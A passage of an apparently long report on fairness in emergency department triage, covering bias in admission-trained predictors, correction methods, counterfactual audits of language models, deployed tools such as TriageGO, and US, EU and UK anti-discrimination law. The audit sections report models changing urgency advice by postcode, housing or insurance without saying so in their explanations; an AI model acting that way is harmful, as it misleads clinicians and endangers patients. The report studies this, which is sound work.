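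Group-specific cut-offs leave the model unchanged but flag patients from different groups at different scores. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* recommends them for hospitals that have bought a model they can't retrain. The protocol in *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children* specifies in advance that researchers will adjust the cut-offs if false negative rates differ between groups by more than ten points.

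Multicalibration corrects a trained model's errors in subgroups. Suppose Asian women with scores between 20% and 30% have an average score of 25%, but doctors admit 31% of them. The algorithm raises those scores by about six points, then moves on to the next subgroup and range of scores. One correction can undo another because each patient belongs to several subgroups, so the algorithm repeats the process until every error is below a set limit.

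Of these corrections, only changing the label can count wrongly discharged patients as having needed care. The other three usually treat the recorded admissions as correct. A developer who knew how often doctors missed patients in each group could also adjust the training for those errors, as Wang, Liu and Levy propose, but few hospitals are likely to know these error rates.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of biased labels with those of other problems in the data. They introduced flaws into the training data of seven datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and tested the models on unaltered data. Removing some or all records of disadvantaged groups caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Wrong labels combined with proxies for group membership could be far more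 harmful. Collecting data on more visits by minority patients may therefore help little if doctors' decisions in those visits were biased.

Enforcing fairness on inaccurate labels can also make a model less accurate for every group. Wang, Liu and Levy put errors into 30% of the women's labels in a dataset about income, then required the model to catch equal shares of positive cases among men and women. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, even though the men's labels were untouched.

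### Single attributes and combinations

A model can seem fair to each race and each sex but be unfair to some combinations of the two. Suppose a model misses 10% of admitted Black men and White women but 20% of admitted Black women and White men. If the four groups are the same size, it misses 15% of Black patients, White patients, men and women alike.

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, by Lett and colleagues (2025), tested whether correcting for combinations of race, ethnicity and gender works better than correcting for each separately. The adult data came from 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess between 2011 and 2019, and the children's data from 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital in the summer of 2019. The researchers trained logistic regression and tree-based models, and repeated each experiment with 100 random splits of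 the data.

They used multicalibration to reduce calibration error. To reduce missed cases, they used a training method that maximises overall accuracy while lowering the false negative rate of whichever group has the highest. They did not aim for equal false negative rates across groups, because a developer can achieve those by making the model worse for the groups it serves best.

| Average across combined groups | No correction | Each attribute separately | Combinations |
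|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate, children | 10.8% | – | 10.2% |

Correcting for combinations reduced the number of missed patients by 17 per 1,000 admissions in an average group of adults. The paper gives the relative reduction as 11.9% in one place and 11.3% in another. Overall accuracy barely changed. In the adult data, both the original and the corrected models ranked a random admitted patient above a random discharged one about 85% of the time. For children, the model corrected for missed cases gave more false alarms at very high cut-offs, which would matter if a hospital flagged only a few patients.

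The gains were modest, and differences between groups remained. After correction for combinations, the adult model still missed 19% of admitted Asian men and 14% of admitted Asian women. Results for the smallest groups are very uncertain. The rate for non-Hispanic Native American boys fell to 10.3%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 29% because the children's data include only 28 visits by Native American patients.

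The calibration results are also hard to interpret. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* points out that this kind of error measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A lower error doesn't show whether the model had been overestimating or underestimating how ill a group's patients were, and underestimating is usually worse in triage.

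All of these results use admission as the label. Lett and colleagues rejected equal selection rates as a fairness measure because admission rates differed so much between groups, which is reasonable only if those differences reflect need. In their adult data, doctors admitted 14% of Black patients and 39% of White patients. Licoppe and colleagues found rates of 29% and 43% in the same public dataset, presumably because they selected visits or defined admission differently. A model's fairness score can therefore depend on choices researchers make before training.

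### Choosing among nearly equal models

*Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* presents a method for choosing the fairest of many almost equally accurate models. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) first train an ordinary logistic regression, then generate hundreds of variants with slightly different weights, some without race, sex or both. They keep the variants that fit the data nearly as well as the best model and rank them by a combined fairness index. Clinicians can then review the top ones and choose.

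The researchers tested this on 418,100 adult visits to Beth Israel Deaconess and about 1.7 million visits to Singapore General Hospital. The table shows the largest difference between groups in the share of admitted patients the model correctly identified. The last column gives the ranking measure used for Lett and colleagues' models.

| Method | Gap, US | Gap, Singapore | Correct ranking, US |
|---|---|---|---|
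| No correction | 31.6 points | 29.9 points | 79.0% |
| FAIM | 13.4 | 23.4 | 78.6% |
| Leaving out race and sex | 15.9 | 25.2 | 78.7% |
| Reweighting | 20.6 | 24.4 | 78.9% |
| Fairness rule during training | 3.7 | 3.5 | 70.6% |
| Adjusting outputs by group | 73.4 | – | 59.4% |

Leaving out race and sex achieved 86% of FAIM's improvement in the US data and 72% in the Singapore data, so most of the benefit didn't require the more elaborate method. FAIM's chosen US model excluded race and sex and gave less weight to patients' pain scores, while its Singapore model excluded only race.

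Applying a fairness rule during training nearly closed the gap but made the model less accurate. In the US data, it identified 66% of admitted patients instead of 72%. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises work by Pfohl and colleagues, who recommend adjusting cut-offs after training rather than using such rules, because the rules typically don't improve performance or provide more net benefit.

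Liu and colleagues' results for adjusting outputs by group seem to contradict that advice. Strangely, the gap more than doubled, although the method is designed to equalise error rates. This may reflect how the researchers applied the method, so the result is weak evidence against group-specific cut-offs in general.

### Whether physicians would respond

A fairer model helps patients only if it changes what staff do. Boston Children's Hospital's *Effect of Predictive Model on ED Physician Assessments of Patient Disposition*, registered as NCT06434220, is designed to measure part of this effect, the change in physicians' predictions. Ten emergency physicians will look at live data on patients they are not treating and predict whether each patient will be admitted. They will then see a prediction from either the original model or one corrected for calibration errors in subgroups, along with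 the factors behind it, and predict again. The researchers will compare both of the physician's predictions with whether the patient was admitted.

Boston Children's Hospital has postponed the start of the study from May 2026 to January 2027, so there are no results yet. The study should show whether physicians follow a corrected model as readily as an uncorrected one, although it will include only ten physicians, all from one hospital. It can't show whether the correction helps patients who need a bed and don't get one, because it too will count the actual admission decision as the right answer.

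### Different cut-offs for different groups

Suppose an ED flags group A's patients at a score of 40% and group B's at 33%. A group B patient who scores 36% then goes ahead of a group A patient with the same score. If the scores measure need equally well in both groups, the hospital is treating equally ill people differently because of their group. Lowering group B's cut-off only to equalise error rates would have this effect even if the model was unbiased.

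The reply is that equal scores may not mean equal need. With the 90% and 75% admission rates from the earlier examples, a score of 36% means a 40% chance of needing a bed in group A and a 48% chance in group B. Cut-offs of 40% for group A and 33% for group B both correspond to a 44% chance of need, so in this example a single cut-off would treat patients with equal need differently. The disagreement is therefore partly factual, and a hospital could help settle it by following up the patients it sends home.

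Another objection, from researchers cited in *With Malice Towards None*, is that enforcing equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. A very low cut-off for group B could produce so many false alarms that nurses start to ignore the group's flags. The false alarms would also delay group B's urgent patients.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) defends using different cut-offs for different groups without assuming that the scores are biased. It proposes measuring each group's net benefit, which is the value of the cases caught minus the harm of false alarms, before and after a hospital introduces a model. Suppose the best cut-off for patients would be 20%, but the ED has room only for those above 35%. Lowering the cut-off to 30% for the worst-served group and raising it slightly for everyone else could help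 that group while reducing the total benefit. Whether that trade is fair is a moral question that can't be settled by calculating net benefit. The trade is harder to defend in a waiting room than in a programme with spare places, because each patient who moves up the queue delays someone else who may be just as ill.

Group-specific cut-offs also require knowing every patient's group, but many records have missing or incorrect ethnicity data, and a patient of mixed heritage could gain or lose a place depending on which box a clerk ticked. The cut-offs can also become outdated. If doctors began to admit 90% of the patients who need a bed in each group and the hospital retrained the model on those decisions, the old cut-off of 33% would put some group B patients ahead of sicker patients in group A.

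Group-specific cut-offs therefore seem defensible as a temporary measure if the law allows them and follow-up has shown that patients from different groups with the same score differ in need. They are much harder to justify if the only evidence is a gap in error rates measured on admissions. Improving the label would be a better long-term solution, since it needs no separate rule for each group.

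## Language models tested on identical patients

An admission predictor learns from one health system's records, so it reproduces the decisions of that system's staff. A general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns mainly from text and is then trained further to follow instructions. A nurse or patient describes the case and asks how urgent it is. The model does not need to be trained on an outcome such as admission, so one hospital's habit of admitting too few Black patients does not directly affect its answers. Any bias comes from stereotypes in the text, from assumptions about how certain people live, or from training that makes the model's answers more cautious when someone mentions race. These biases may not favour the same patients as hospital staff do.

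Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, point out that hospitals rarely publish their triage protocols, so a general model was probably not trained on them. On 1,000 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, GPT-4o gave the same ESI level as the nurse 57% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers added 40 similar past cases, with the nurses' scores, to each question. But the model achieved this by imitating the nurses, which can reproduce any bias in their scores.

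Staff attitudes can also affect a model's output through the clinical notes it is given. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, found that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews language models' decisions. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, describe this skew as a shift towards less aggressive treatment.

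### One headache, two postcodes

Researchers look for bias in these models with a counterfactual audit, which changes only a patient's stated or implied group and checks whether the answer changes. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, used a patient with a two-week headache that painkillers do not relieve, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent attention whoever the patient is. The audit has four steps:

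1. Write the case without personal details, and ask the model to choose between the ED, a doctor's appointment and care at home.
2. Add one sentence. In one version the patient gives the postcode 77005, a part of Houston where the median household income is $229,267. In another it is 77026, where the median is $39,211. Other versions mention public housing or private insurance, and an audit of race would change only the patient's race.
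3. Send each version many times, because the same question can produce different answers. Wong sent each postcode to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 150 times.
4. Compare the answers. Gemini chose the ED 58% of the time for the wealthy Houston postcode and 68% for the poor one.

Many audits instead report a flip rate, the share of paired answers that differ between versions. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often a model contradicts itself. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, repeated identical questions to six models and found that 2.5% to 23.7% of paired answers differed. They also show that, for a yes-or-no answer, the expected flip rate is:

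flip rate = average self-disagreement + (difference in probability)²

Across six pairs of postcodes, Gemini chose the ED 63.7% of the time for wealthy areas and 75.1% for poor ones. If its answers varied randomly at those rates, two answers for the same type of area would differ about 42% of the time, and answers for a wealthy and a poor area would differ only 1.3 percentage points more often. An audit that counted how often the answer changed could easily miss this bias, but comparing the two rates makes it obvious.

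### Stated poverty and implied poverty

Wong tested three models on the headache case.

| Model | Lowest and highest ED rate by stated circumstances | Poor postcodes compared with wealthy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (nicer area) to 73% (uninsured or public housing) | +11.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance) to 100% (uninsured) | −0.1 points (could be chance) |
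| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) to 100% (uninsured) | +2.0 points, but higher in only 2 of 6 pairs |

Wong concludes that all three models send poorer patients to the ED more often. The pattern is clear for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT. GPT's lowest and highest rates are both for uninsured patients and differ by only four answers out of the 30 given for each version, so they provide little evidence about the effect of poverty.

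A nurse reading Gemini's explanations would not have noticed the effect. The model's average rating of the headache's severity was between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 whatever the patient's stated circumstances, and none of its 2,100 answers to versions with a postcode mentioned income, cost or location.

Wong then told the models to judge urgency without regard to occupation, insurance or address. The instruction eliminated Claude's 37-point spread. It cut Gemini's spread from 50 points to 17 and its postcode gap from 11.4 to 5.8, although the gap between the two San Francisco Bay Area postcodes widened.

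Such instructions can also backfire. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the sex and first name of patients in 9,346 cases based on Boston records. An instruction to ignore demographics left Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate at 11.7%, but raised GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Deleting name, age and sex from the case cut Gemini's flip rate to 0.5%, but barely changed DeepSeek-V3.1's. Deleting age also removes clinically relevant information.

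### Whether access to care should count

Wong suggests that the models send poorer patients to the ED as a precaution, on the assumption that they will struggle to see a doctor elsewhere. This is a guess based on the direction of the effect, since the models' output did not include that reason. If it is right, these referrals may be a sensible response to risk.

Suppose 10 in 100 patients with a milder complaint have a serious illness that a clinic visit within a week would catch. If 90% of insured patients get such a visit but only 50% of uninsured patients do, sending everyone home misses one serious illness per 100 insured patients and five per 100 uninsured patients. Because staying away from the ED is riskier for an uninsured patient with the same symptoms, it seems reasonable to take a stated lack of insurance into account.

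A postcode is a much weaker reason. If 20% of people in a poor area and 5% in a wealthy one are uninsured, the expected misses are 1.8 per 100 in the poor area and 1.2 per 100 in the wealthy one. Most patients in both areas have insurance, so a model that assumed patients from the poor area were uninsured would often be wrong. Its output could instead include a question about whether the patient can see a doctor this week.

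The access argument also doesn't justify the answers to this case, because the headache needs urgent assessment in every patient. The more worrying result is therefore that Gemini sent patients from wealthy postcodes to the ED only 58% to 72% of the time. Wong makes the same point, describing the disparity as under-triage of wealthier patients.

The argument is weaker still inside an ED. Once a patient has arrived, their chance of getting an appointment next week hardly affects how much an extra hour in the waiting room would harm them. Rating patients as more urgent because they are poor would put them ahead of equally ill people. This might offset the slightly longer waits that deprived patients face in England, but only if the model favoured the same patients whom staff delay, and by about the right amount.

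### Larger audits of race, housing and income

The best-known audit, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), found a similar but much smaller upward shift in urgency. The researchers gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases, presenting each case without a social label and with each of 23 labels. Across all models, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients got about 1.5 to 1.8 more urgent ratings per 100 cases than patients with no label. When the researchers analysed the models separately, only two of the nine showed significant differences in urgency.

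Other recommendations changed more. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and less testing for low-income ones, which resembles the familiar disadvantage of poorer patients. A model can therefore favour a group on one question and disadvantage it on another. *Nature Medicine* published a larger version in April 2025, with 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*.

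The October 2026 audit, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers, using records of 352 visits to a children's ED and 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook. The researchers added one line of context to each case and told the models to ignore social details. The table shows how often the added line changed the ESI level that Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, gave the 352 children.

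| Line added | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% |

The relevant comparison is between the two lines in each pair. Stating that a child spoke English changed 19% of scores even though the description of the symptoms was the same, which means that much of the sensitivity is to any added text. Race made little difference to whether scores moved up or down. Housing and language made a large difference, and the disadvantaged child was again more likely to move up.

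Larger models and models with medical training did not reliably give more consistent scores. Demographic lines changed about 53% of the scores from GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger open model from OpenAI, and 72% of those from one version of Google's MedGemma. On the handbook-style cases, they changed only 26% of GPT-OSS-120B's scores, so tests on tidy written cases may understate how much some models' scores change with real notes.

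The most consistent model was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 117,000 cases with nurses' ESI scores. Adding demographic lines changed only 4.6% of its scores. The model did respond to added text, since it gave every child a more urgent score when the added line described a seizure. However, it moved children from affluent areas to a less urgent level in 5.1% of cases, compared with 1.1% for children from deprived areas.

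### Clues that stand in for group

Real notes often imply a patient's circumstances without naming a group. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such clues on GPT-4o-mini, using 220 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess. Each clue had two opposite wordings, such as regular follow-up with a family doctor and no family doctor. For three quarters of the clues, the two wordings led to significantly different average ESI scores. Some other clues moved the score in the same direction with both wordings, which suggests the model was reacting to the topic rather than to the meaning of the sentence.

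GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. This can produce a racial gap because White patients in the Boston records were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same nurse-assigned ESI level. Unlike the effects of stated poverty, the resulting bias favours White patients, who already tend to get more urgent scores.

Zhang's total probably overstates the problem, because several clues contain medical information. The manual worker "reports frequent fatigue", and another patient fears a violent partner. A nurse might reasonably ask more questions in both cases. Ambulance arrival is also a real but imperfect sign of serious illness, so removing it from the model could make triage less accurate.

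### Newer models and stated race

The newest audit, Young and Matthews' November 2026 study of pain, covers 17 models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models assessed six cases written for the study and 50 written by a clinician, with the patient's race and sex either stated or implied by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The few differences that survived correction within a single model favoured Black patients.

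This is good evidence that these models do not rate Black patients' pain much lower when everything else is identical. The evidence on treatment is weaker, because the tests on four models and six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White man got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration.

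A product in public use also showed no clear racial gap, but the test was too small to settle the question. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) sent 960 questions to OpenAI's consumer health service. The service under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 against them. Mentioning problems with insurance, transport or work also had no significant effect, unlike in Wong's test.

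In one version of a diabetic emergency, the service under-triaged the Black patient in four of eight answers and the White patient in one of eight. A gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The danger to patients in general was clearer, since the service under-triaged the patient in 52% of its answers about emergencies. Most of those errors came from a single asthma scenario.

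Combinations of race and sex may still matter. Lee and colleagues created 12 versions of each of about 190 Boston patients and found that differences by sex were larger in some racial groups. The seven models they tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are now old. None of these audits seems to include the latest flagship models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so it is unknown whether those models also lean towards poorer patients.

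### From a changed answer to harm

A written case leaves out much of what a triage nurse uses. The Young and Matthews study of sex bias lists the patient's general appearance, effort of breathing, ability to walk and mental state, and what relatives or the ambulance crew report. With these details, a model might rely less on a postcode, or it might find more clues to the patient's group.

A counterfactual audit also cannot detect bias already in the facts of the case. If a nurse recorded too low a pain score for a Black patient, the audit keeps that score and changes only the patient's race, so the model gives the same answer twice and passes. In the pain study's pilot, models repeated a stated pain rating in 60% to 100% of answers, so they would probably reproduce such an error. The retrained Qwen model has a similar weakness, because it could have learned nurses' unequal scoring through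 complaints or vital signs while hardly reacting to a line stating the patient's race.

A biased answer harms a patient only if it changes what staff do and the resulting delay matters. A 2026 triage study in *npj Digital Medicine* comes closest to measuring this. Young and Matthews describe it as judging changes in priority against patients' outcomes. The study found harmful changes when the case mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, frequent visits or age, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. The homelessness finding is a reason not to call the upward shifts in other audits protective. Like those audits, though, this study tested models' answers rather than the care of patients whom a model had triaged.

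## Triage algorithms in hospital use and the law on discrimination

Some hospitals already use predictive tools to help triage patients. The best-documented is TriageGO, from Johns Hopkins. Several Johns Hopkins hospitals have replaced ESI triage with a nurse's assessment plus the tool's recommendation, according to Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. Yale's health system introduced TriageGO at three EDs between May 2021 and April 2023.

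### TriageGO at Yale

The Yale version uses a patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, complaint and current medical problems. If the predicted risk of critical illness or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it uses the predicted chance of admission to help choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and can accept or overrule it.

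Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, compared the 180 days before launch at each Yale ED with 180 days after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Left before a decision to admit or discharge | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Median length of stay | 311 min | 292 min |
| Visits, without those who left | 81,464 | 89,259 |

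After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. This may overstate its effect, because they compared each ED with its own past while other things were also changing. Beth Liebhardt, who runs emergency services at Yale New Haven Hospital, told Yale Daily News that the hospital had also improved patient flow and physicians' processes. The extra visits, which the researchers credit to freed capacity, could partly reflect patients returning after the pandemic. Levin and one co-author, Jeremiah Hinson, are entitled to royalties from the tool, and the parent company of the firm that sells it funded the study.

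Hospitals have a financial reason to buy such a tool regardless of its effect on fairness. Yale's revenue rose by $15.4 million, of which $12.6 million was extra margin under an accounting method that treats most ED costs as fixed.

The study does not report waiting times or lengths of stay by race, language or insurance, and Levin and colleagues leave equity to future work. This omission is serious because the largest change was in the levels that depend on predicted admission, the label most exposed to doctors' bias. Suppose the tool recommends level 3 above a 10% chance of admission and can tell groups A and B apart. With the 90% and 75% admission rates from the earlier examples, patients would reach level 3 at an 11% chance of needing a bed in group A, but at a 13% chance in group B. More of group B's sicker patients would therefore be placed at level 4. They might wait less if they went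 to a fast track, but they could get less thorough care.

Hinson and colleagues addressed equity at the Yale sites in their 2025 paper. Three of its seven authors had ties to Beckman Coulter, a sister company of the tool's seller. A webinar notice from Becker's Hospital Review, *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, presents this work and a companion study as evidence of more accurate detection of severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups", and advertises a 33% cut in the time to initial care. It gives no figures by group, and better detection of severe illness doesn't show that the gaps in waiting times narrowed.

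Another claim in the notice, the "safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients", is misleading. The 18.7% is the relative fall in level 3's share of visits. The number of level-3 visits fell by 11%, and neither figure shows that the change was safe.

Liebhardt told Yale Daily News that the gaps in Yale's queue would probably look different if researchers repeated their study today. This expectation is plausible for gaps that come from the triage levels, but most patients who were passed over at Yale were passed over for someone at the same level. A tool that only recommends levels does not directly change that.

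### Other tools

UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts began testing Mednition's KATE AI at two EDs in February 2023. It then announced an expansion to seven, according to *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals* in Becker's Hospital Review. Like TriageGO, the tool supports triage nurses. No published study seems to compare waits by race or income before and after its launch.

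Kaiser's tool is at an earlier stage. AHRQ describes a plan to introduce it at 21 EDs, for children and adults, but gives no launch date or results. The team plans to check the inputs for bias and to favor models that perform well with the least biased inputs. It will then measure how quickly critically ill patients get care, how well staff identify fast-track patients, and length of stay. Equity is one of the project's aims, but the plan does not mention comparing any of these measures between racial or income groups.

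The Mount Sinai model that predicted admission slightly better than nurses had not yet influenced care when its results came out. The health system planned to test it in live use and measure boarding times and throughput, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

In England, the best-known national tool forecasts how many emergency patients each hospital will admit over the coming weeks. Managers use it to plan beds and staff, and triage nurses are not involved.

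### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every American hospital. A regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, deals with tools that support decisions about care. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, has three parts:

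- A hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, so it should apply to the ESI. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) says the rule does not cover tools for scheduling or staffing, so a forecast of tonight's admissions is probably exempt. The law firm also notes that the hospital is responsible for its own use of a tool, whatever the developer's legal position.

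The second part creates an odd incentive. If a developer removes race, sex and age but keeps postcode and insurance, the hospital may no longer have a specific duty to look for bias in the tool, although the general ban still applies. TriageGO uses age and sex, so hospitals that use it do have that duty.

The Office for Civil Rights at the federal health department (HHS) enforces the rule, and patients can also sue. The office's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) suggests that reasonable efforts by hospitals might include asking vendors which inputs a tool uses, keeping a register of risky tools, letting staff override and report suspect recommendations, and auditing the tool in real use. The office would expect more from a large hospital than from a small practice. As an example, it suggested that hospitals using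 pulse oximeters train staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble in patients of colour.

None of these steps is required. One suggested test checks whether a tool's output varies with a patient's recorded race, so it would miss a biased label that affects the scores through other inputs. The office issued the letter ten days before a change of administration, so its advice may carry less weight now.

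#### The rule's present status

The general ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among them, and the government confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the remaining provisions are in force. The government's 2026 agenda includes a new proposal under Section 1557. The Center for Reproductive Rights expects it to concern sex discrimination (*Trump Administration Releases the Long Overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*), but it could cover more than that.

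A change to the regulations under another civil rights law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may matter more. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Until July 2026, HHS's regulations also banned practices that unintentionally harmed one group more than others. HHS then removed this "disparate-impact" liability, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

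The change applies only to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS or the courts may interpret the two the same way. Bias in a triage tool is usually unintentional, so if Section 1557 also required proof of intent, a patient whose urgency a tool had underestimated would have a much harder case.

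The department also removed a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach groups they served poorly. A lower cut-off for Black patients, one possible correction for a biased model, therefore looks legally risky. Training the model on a better label would be safer.

Hospitals may also find it harder to learn how a tool works and what risks it carries. In December 2025 the government proposed to stop requiring developers of certified record systems to supply AI "model cards", which describe both. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* reports that officials expected to finalise the change in August 2026. Without model cards, a hospital would have to require this disclosure in its contracts.

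### Triage under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of systems that prioritise ED patients without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool seems to qualify even if a person makes the final decision, because the Commission also includes software that ranks emergency calls for a human call-taker. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* describes draft guidelines under which a whole system may be high-risk if one of its modules does triage.

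In July 2026 the EU postponed these obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The later date covers medical devices. It may therefore apply to a tool like TriageGO, whose estimates of the risk of critical illness look like clinical assessment.

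The rules also make a large exception for older tools. A system on the market before December 2027 has to meet the Annex III requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those for public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. A private hospital could therefore buy a triage tool in 2027 and use it unchanged for years without the new requirements applying.

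Once the rules apply, a hospital must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Before first using an Annex III system, public hospitals and private providers of public services must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. National authorities enforce most of these rules, but the EU's AI Office takes over when the same company makes both the triage tool and the general-purpose model it is built on.

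The 2026 changes also make it easier to test for ethnic bias. Data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity data, and an exception for detecting bias used to cover only developers of high-risk systems. Orrick reports that the exception is now wider, but it applies only where the data are strictly necessary and with safeguards such as pseudonyms and prompt deletion. The exception does not require anyone to test for bias, and it helps little in a country like Sweden, where health records don't contain ethnicity.

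### Britain's Equality Act

The EU's Act does not bind hospitals in Britain. The main duty there comes from section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies, including NHS hospitals, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. They must consider the effects of a policy before and while carrying it out, but the duty does not guarantee equal waits.

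In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the duty by using facial recognition cameras without properly checking the software for racial or sex bias. The court had no proof that the software was biased, and the manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse the force. An NHS hospital that launched a triage predictor based on the vendor's assurances could lose a legal challenge for the same reason.

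The Act also bans indirect discrimination, where a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A hospital can defend the practice by showing it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as treating the sickest first. British patients can therefore challenge a tool over its effects alone, which the American department no longer allows under Title VI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the section 149 duty, and people affected can ask a court to review the hospital's decision.

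### Protection for poorer patients

Poverty has much weaker protection than race in all three systems. The American rule does not include it among the protected characteristics. Another American law, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, requires EDs to examine everyone who comes and forbids them to delay the examination to ask about insurance. Hospitals therefore cannot turn away uninsured patients, but a predictor that gave these patients slightly lower scores would probably not violate the Act.

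The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination based on "social origin" and "property" as well as race and language, so an assessment of fundamental rights could reasonably cover poorer patients. But the EU has a directive against racial discrimination in health care and none against discrimination based on poverty.

Britain's Equality Act does not list poverty among its protected characteristics. Section 1 sets out a separate duty for public bodies to consider socioeconomic inequality when they make strategic decisions. Ministers have brought this duty into force in Scotland and Wales, but had not done so in England when the main English studies of waiting times were published. English health boards must consider inequalities in access to care. This duty is broad enough to cover deprivation, but it gives individual patients little basis to sue.

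A tool that made poorer patients wait longer could therefore be lawful, unless it also disadvantaged a protected group. Hospitals that care about the income gap in waiting times will have to measure it without a legal requirement to do so.

### Checking a tool before and after launch

An adequate check starts before staff see any recommendations. The hospital runs the tool silently for several months, storing its scores while nurses triage as usual, and continues to record the same things after launch. For each visit, the record should contain:

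- the patient's ethnicity, preferred language, need for an interpreter, and insurance or neighbourhood deprivation, with a note of which are missing
- the level the nurse chose before seeing the recommendation, the tool's level, the final level and the reason for any override
- the times of arrival, triage, placement in a room and first assessment, along with the order in which staff called patients
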